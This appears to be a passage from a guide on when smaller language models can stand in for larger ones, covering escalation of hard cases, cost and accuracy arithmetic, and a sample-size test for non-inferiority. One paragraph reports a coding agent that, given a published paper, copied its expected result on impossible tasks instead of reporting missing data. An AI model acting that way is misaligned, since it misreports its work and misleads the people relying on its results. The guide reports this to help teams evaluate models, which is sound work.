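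Some remedies can transfer directly from a small model to larger ones. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs without rewriting more code than necessary. Inserting its written reasoning into larger models' answers made those models edit more precisely too. The larger models were already better at fixing bugs, so the reasoning only had to change how they approached the task.

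In all three cases, the small models could already do the task to some extent. The evidence is thin, but findings seem more likely to carry over to larger models when the small model is above the threshold and the finding is about a pattern or an order rather than an amount. Testing three or more sizes also helps, because a trend that weakens or reverses between them may not hold at larger sizes.

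### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A team can have a smaller model answer first and escalate the hard cases to a larger one. If the small model costs 1 cent per answer and the large one 20 cents, escalating 15% of cases costs 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 cents per answer on average. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) combined small models with a large one to label the sentiment and toxicity of texts. This took at least 60% fewer calls to the large model than using it for every text, and accuracy rose by several points.

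Escalation needs a visible sign that the first answer has failed. A program can detect an empty reply or code that crashes, but it can't tell a wrong number from a right one by appearance. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026) describes a classification task in which Qwen 3.7 Plus failed 39.5% of the time, mostly with answers that were too short, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 failed 27.5% of the time, mostly by choosing the wrong category. Qwen could still be the better model to ask first, because more of its failures are easy to catch. Fronset sells a service that routes requests between models, so it has an interest in the method, but the argument doesn't depend on its figures.

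Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, provide numbers that show how much hidden errors matter. They gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked for 221 results. Both agents ran frontier models, but the arithmetic is the same for a small model and a large one. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% right, visibly failed on 17.8%, and gave a wrong answer on the remaining 20.1%. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% right. If Codex answered first and passed its visible failures to Claude Code, which then solved 93.4% of them, the pair would score

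62.1% + 0.178 × 93.4% = 78.7%

Even a perfect second model couldn't raise the score above 79.9%, because it would never see the other wrong answers.

Extra context can make a model less likely to report that it cannot complete a task. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code correctly reported this every time. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, Claude Code reported the problem only 63.3% of the time and tended to copy the expected result from the paper instead.

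A team can flag some errors by asking the small model the same question several times, or by asking two small models, and escalating whenever the answers disagree. This misses systematic errors, which a second model from the same family may well share. The team should also send a random sample of the accepted answers to a person or a larger model. If 3% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

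### A test before relying on a smaller model

A published benchmark rarely matches a team's own documents and questions, so the team should run its own test before it relies on a smaller model:

1. *Collect real tasks with known answers.* They should come from the team's own work, preferably unpublished, and include some where the right answer is "no effect" or "the data can't settle this". In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent found no significant difference in tooth loss between humans and other primates, yet rated the claim that humans lose more teeth at 60 out of 100.
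2. *Supply all the data.* A person should check that each question can be answered from the material, or is meant to be unanswerable.
3. *Give a frontier model the same items.* If it fails too, the item may be faulty, or the job may be too hard for any current model. Both models should use the same harness, the software that lets a model open files and run code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, found that GPT-5.4 reproduced published results better in one harness than in two others.
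4. *Score the component skills separately.* For the annual reports, these are finding the two figures, dividing them correctly, choosing the right comparison and interpreting the result. A model that fails only at interpretation can still extract the data.
5. *Use several prompts, chosen in advance, and report them all.* By picking among their models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real one.
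6. *Decide in advance how much worse the smaller model may be.* The team should accept the model only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies within that margin.

The number of questions depends on the margin and on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about the difference. If the models are equally good, the number needed is about

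n = 6.2 × (share of questions only one model gets right) / margin²

The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of accepting an equally good model and a 5% chance of accepting one whose true shortfall equals the margin.

| Share that only one model gets right | Questions needed, 5-point margin | Questions needed, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 62 |
| 20% | 496 | 124 |
| 30% | 744 | 186 |

Suppose the team asks 250 questions with a 5-point margin. Only the frontier model is right on 14, and only the small one on 11. The small model's shortfall is 3 questions, or 1.2 points. To find the upper limit of the shortfall, the team adds 1.645 standard errors:

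1.2% + 1.645 × √(14 + 11 − 3²/250) / 250 = 1.2% + 3.3% = 4.5%

That is below 5 points, so the small model passes. With a split of 17 to 8, the shortfall would have been 3.6 points and the upper limit 6.9, so the model would not pass. It might still be less than 5 points worse, but the team would need more questions to find out.

Ten questions about one table provide less evidence than ten questions about different tables, because a model that misreads the table may get them all wrong. Similarly, one question asked with five prompts provides less evidence than five different questions. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) therefore resamples whole tasks to calculate its confidence intervals, which keeps related results together.

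Many comparisons are much smaller than this. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) compared three sizes of Claude as judges on 10 cases. The largest found no failures that the middle one had missed, so the paper used the middle one for the rest of the study. But if the largest judge found an extra failure in one case out of five on average, it would still find none in a sample of 10 cases about 11% of the time.
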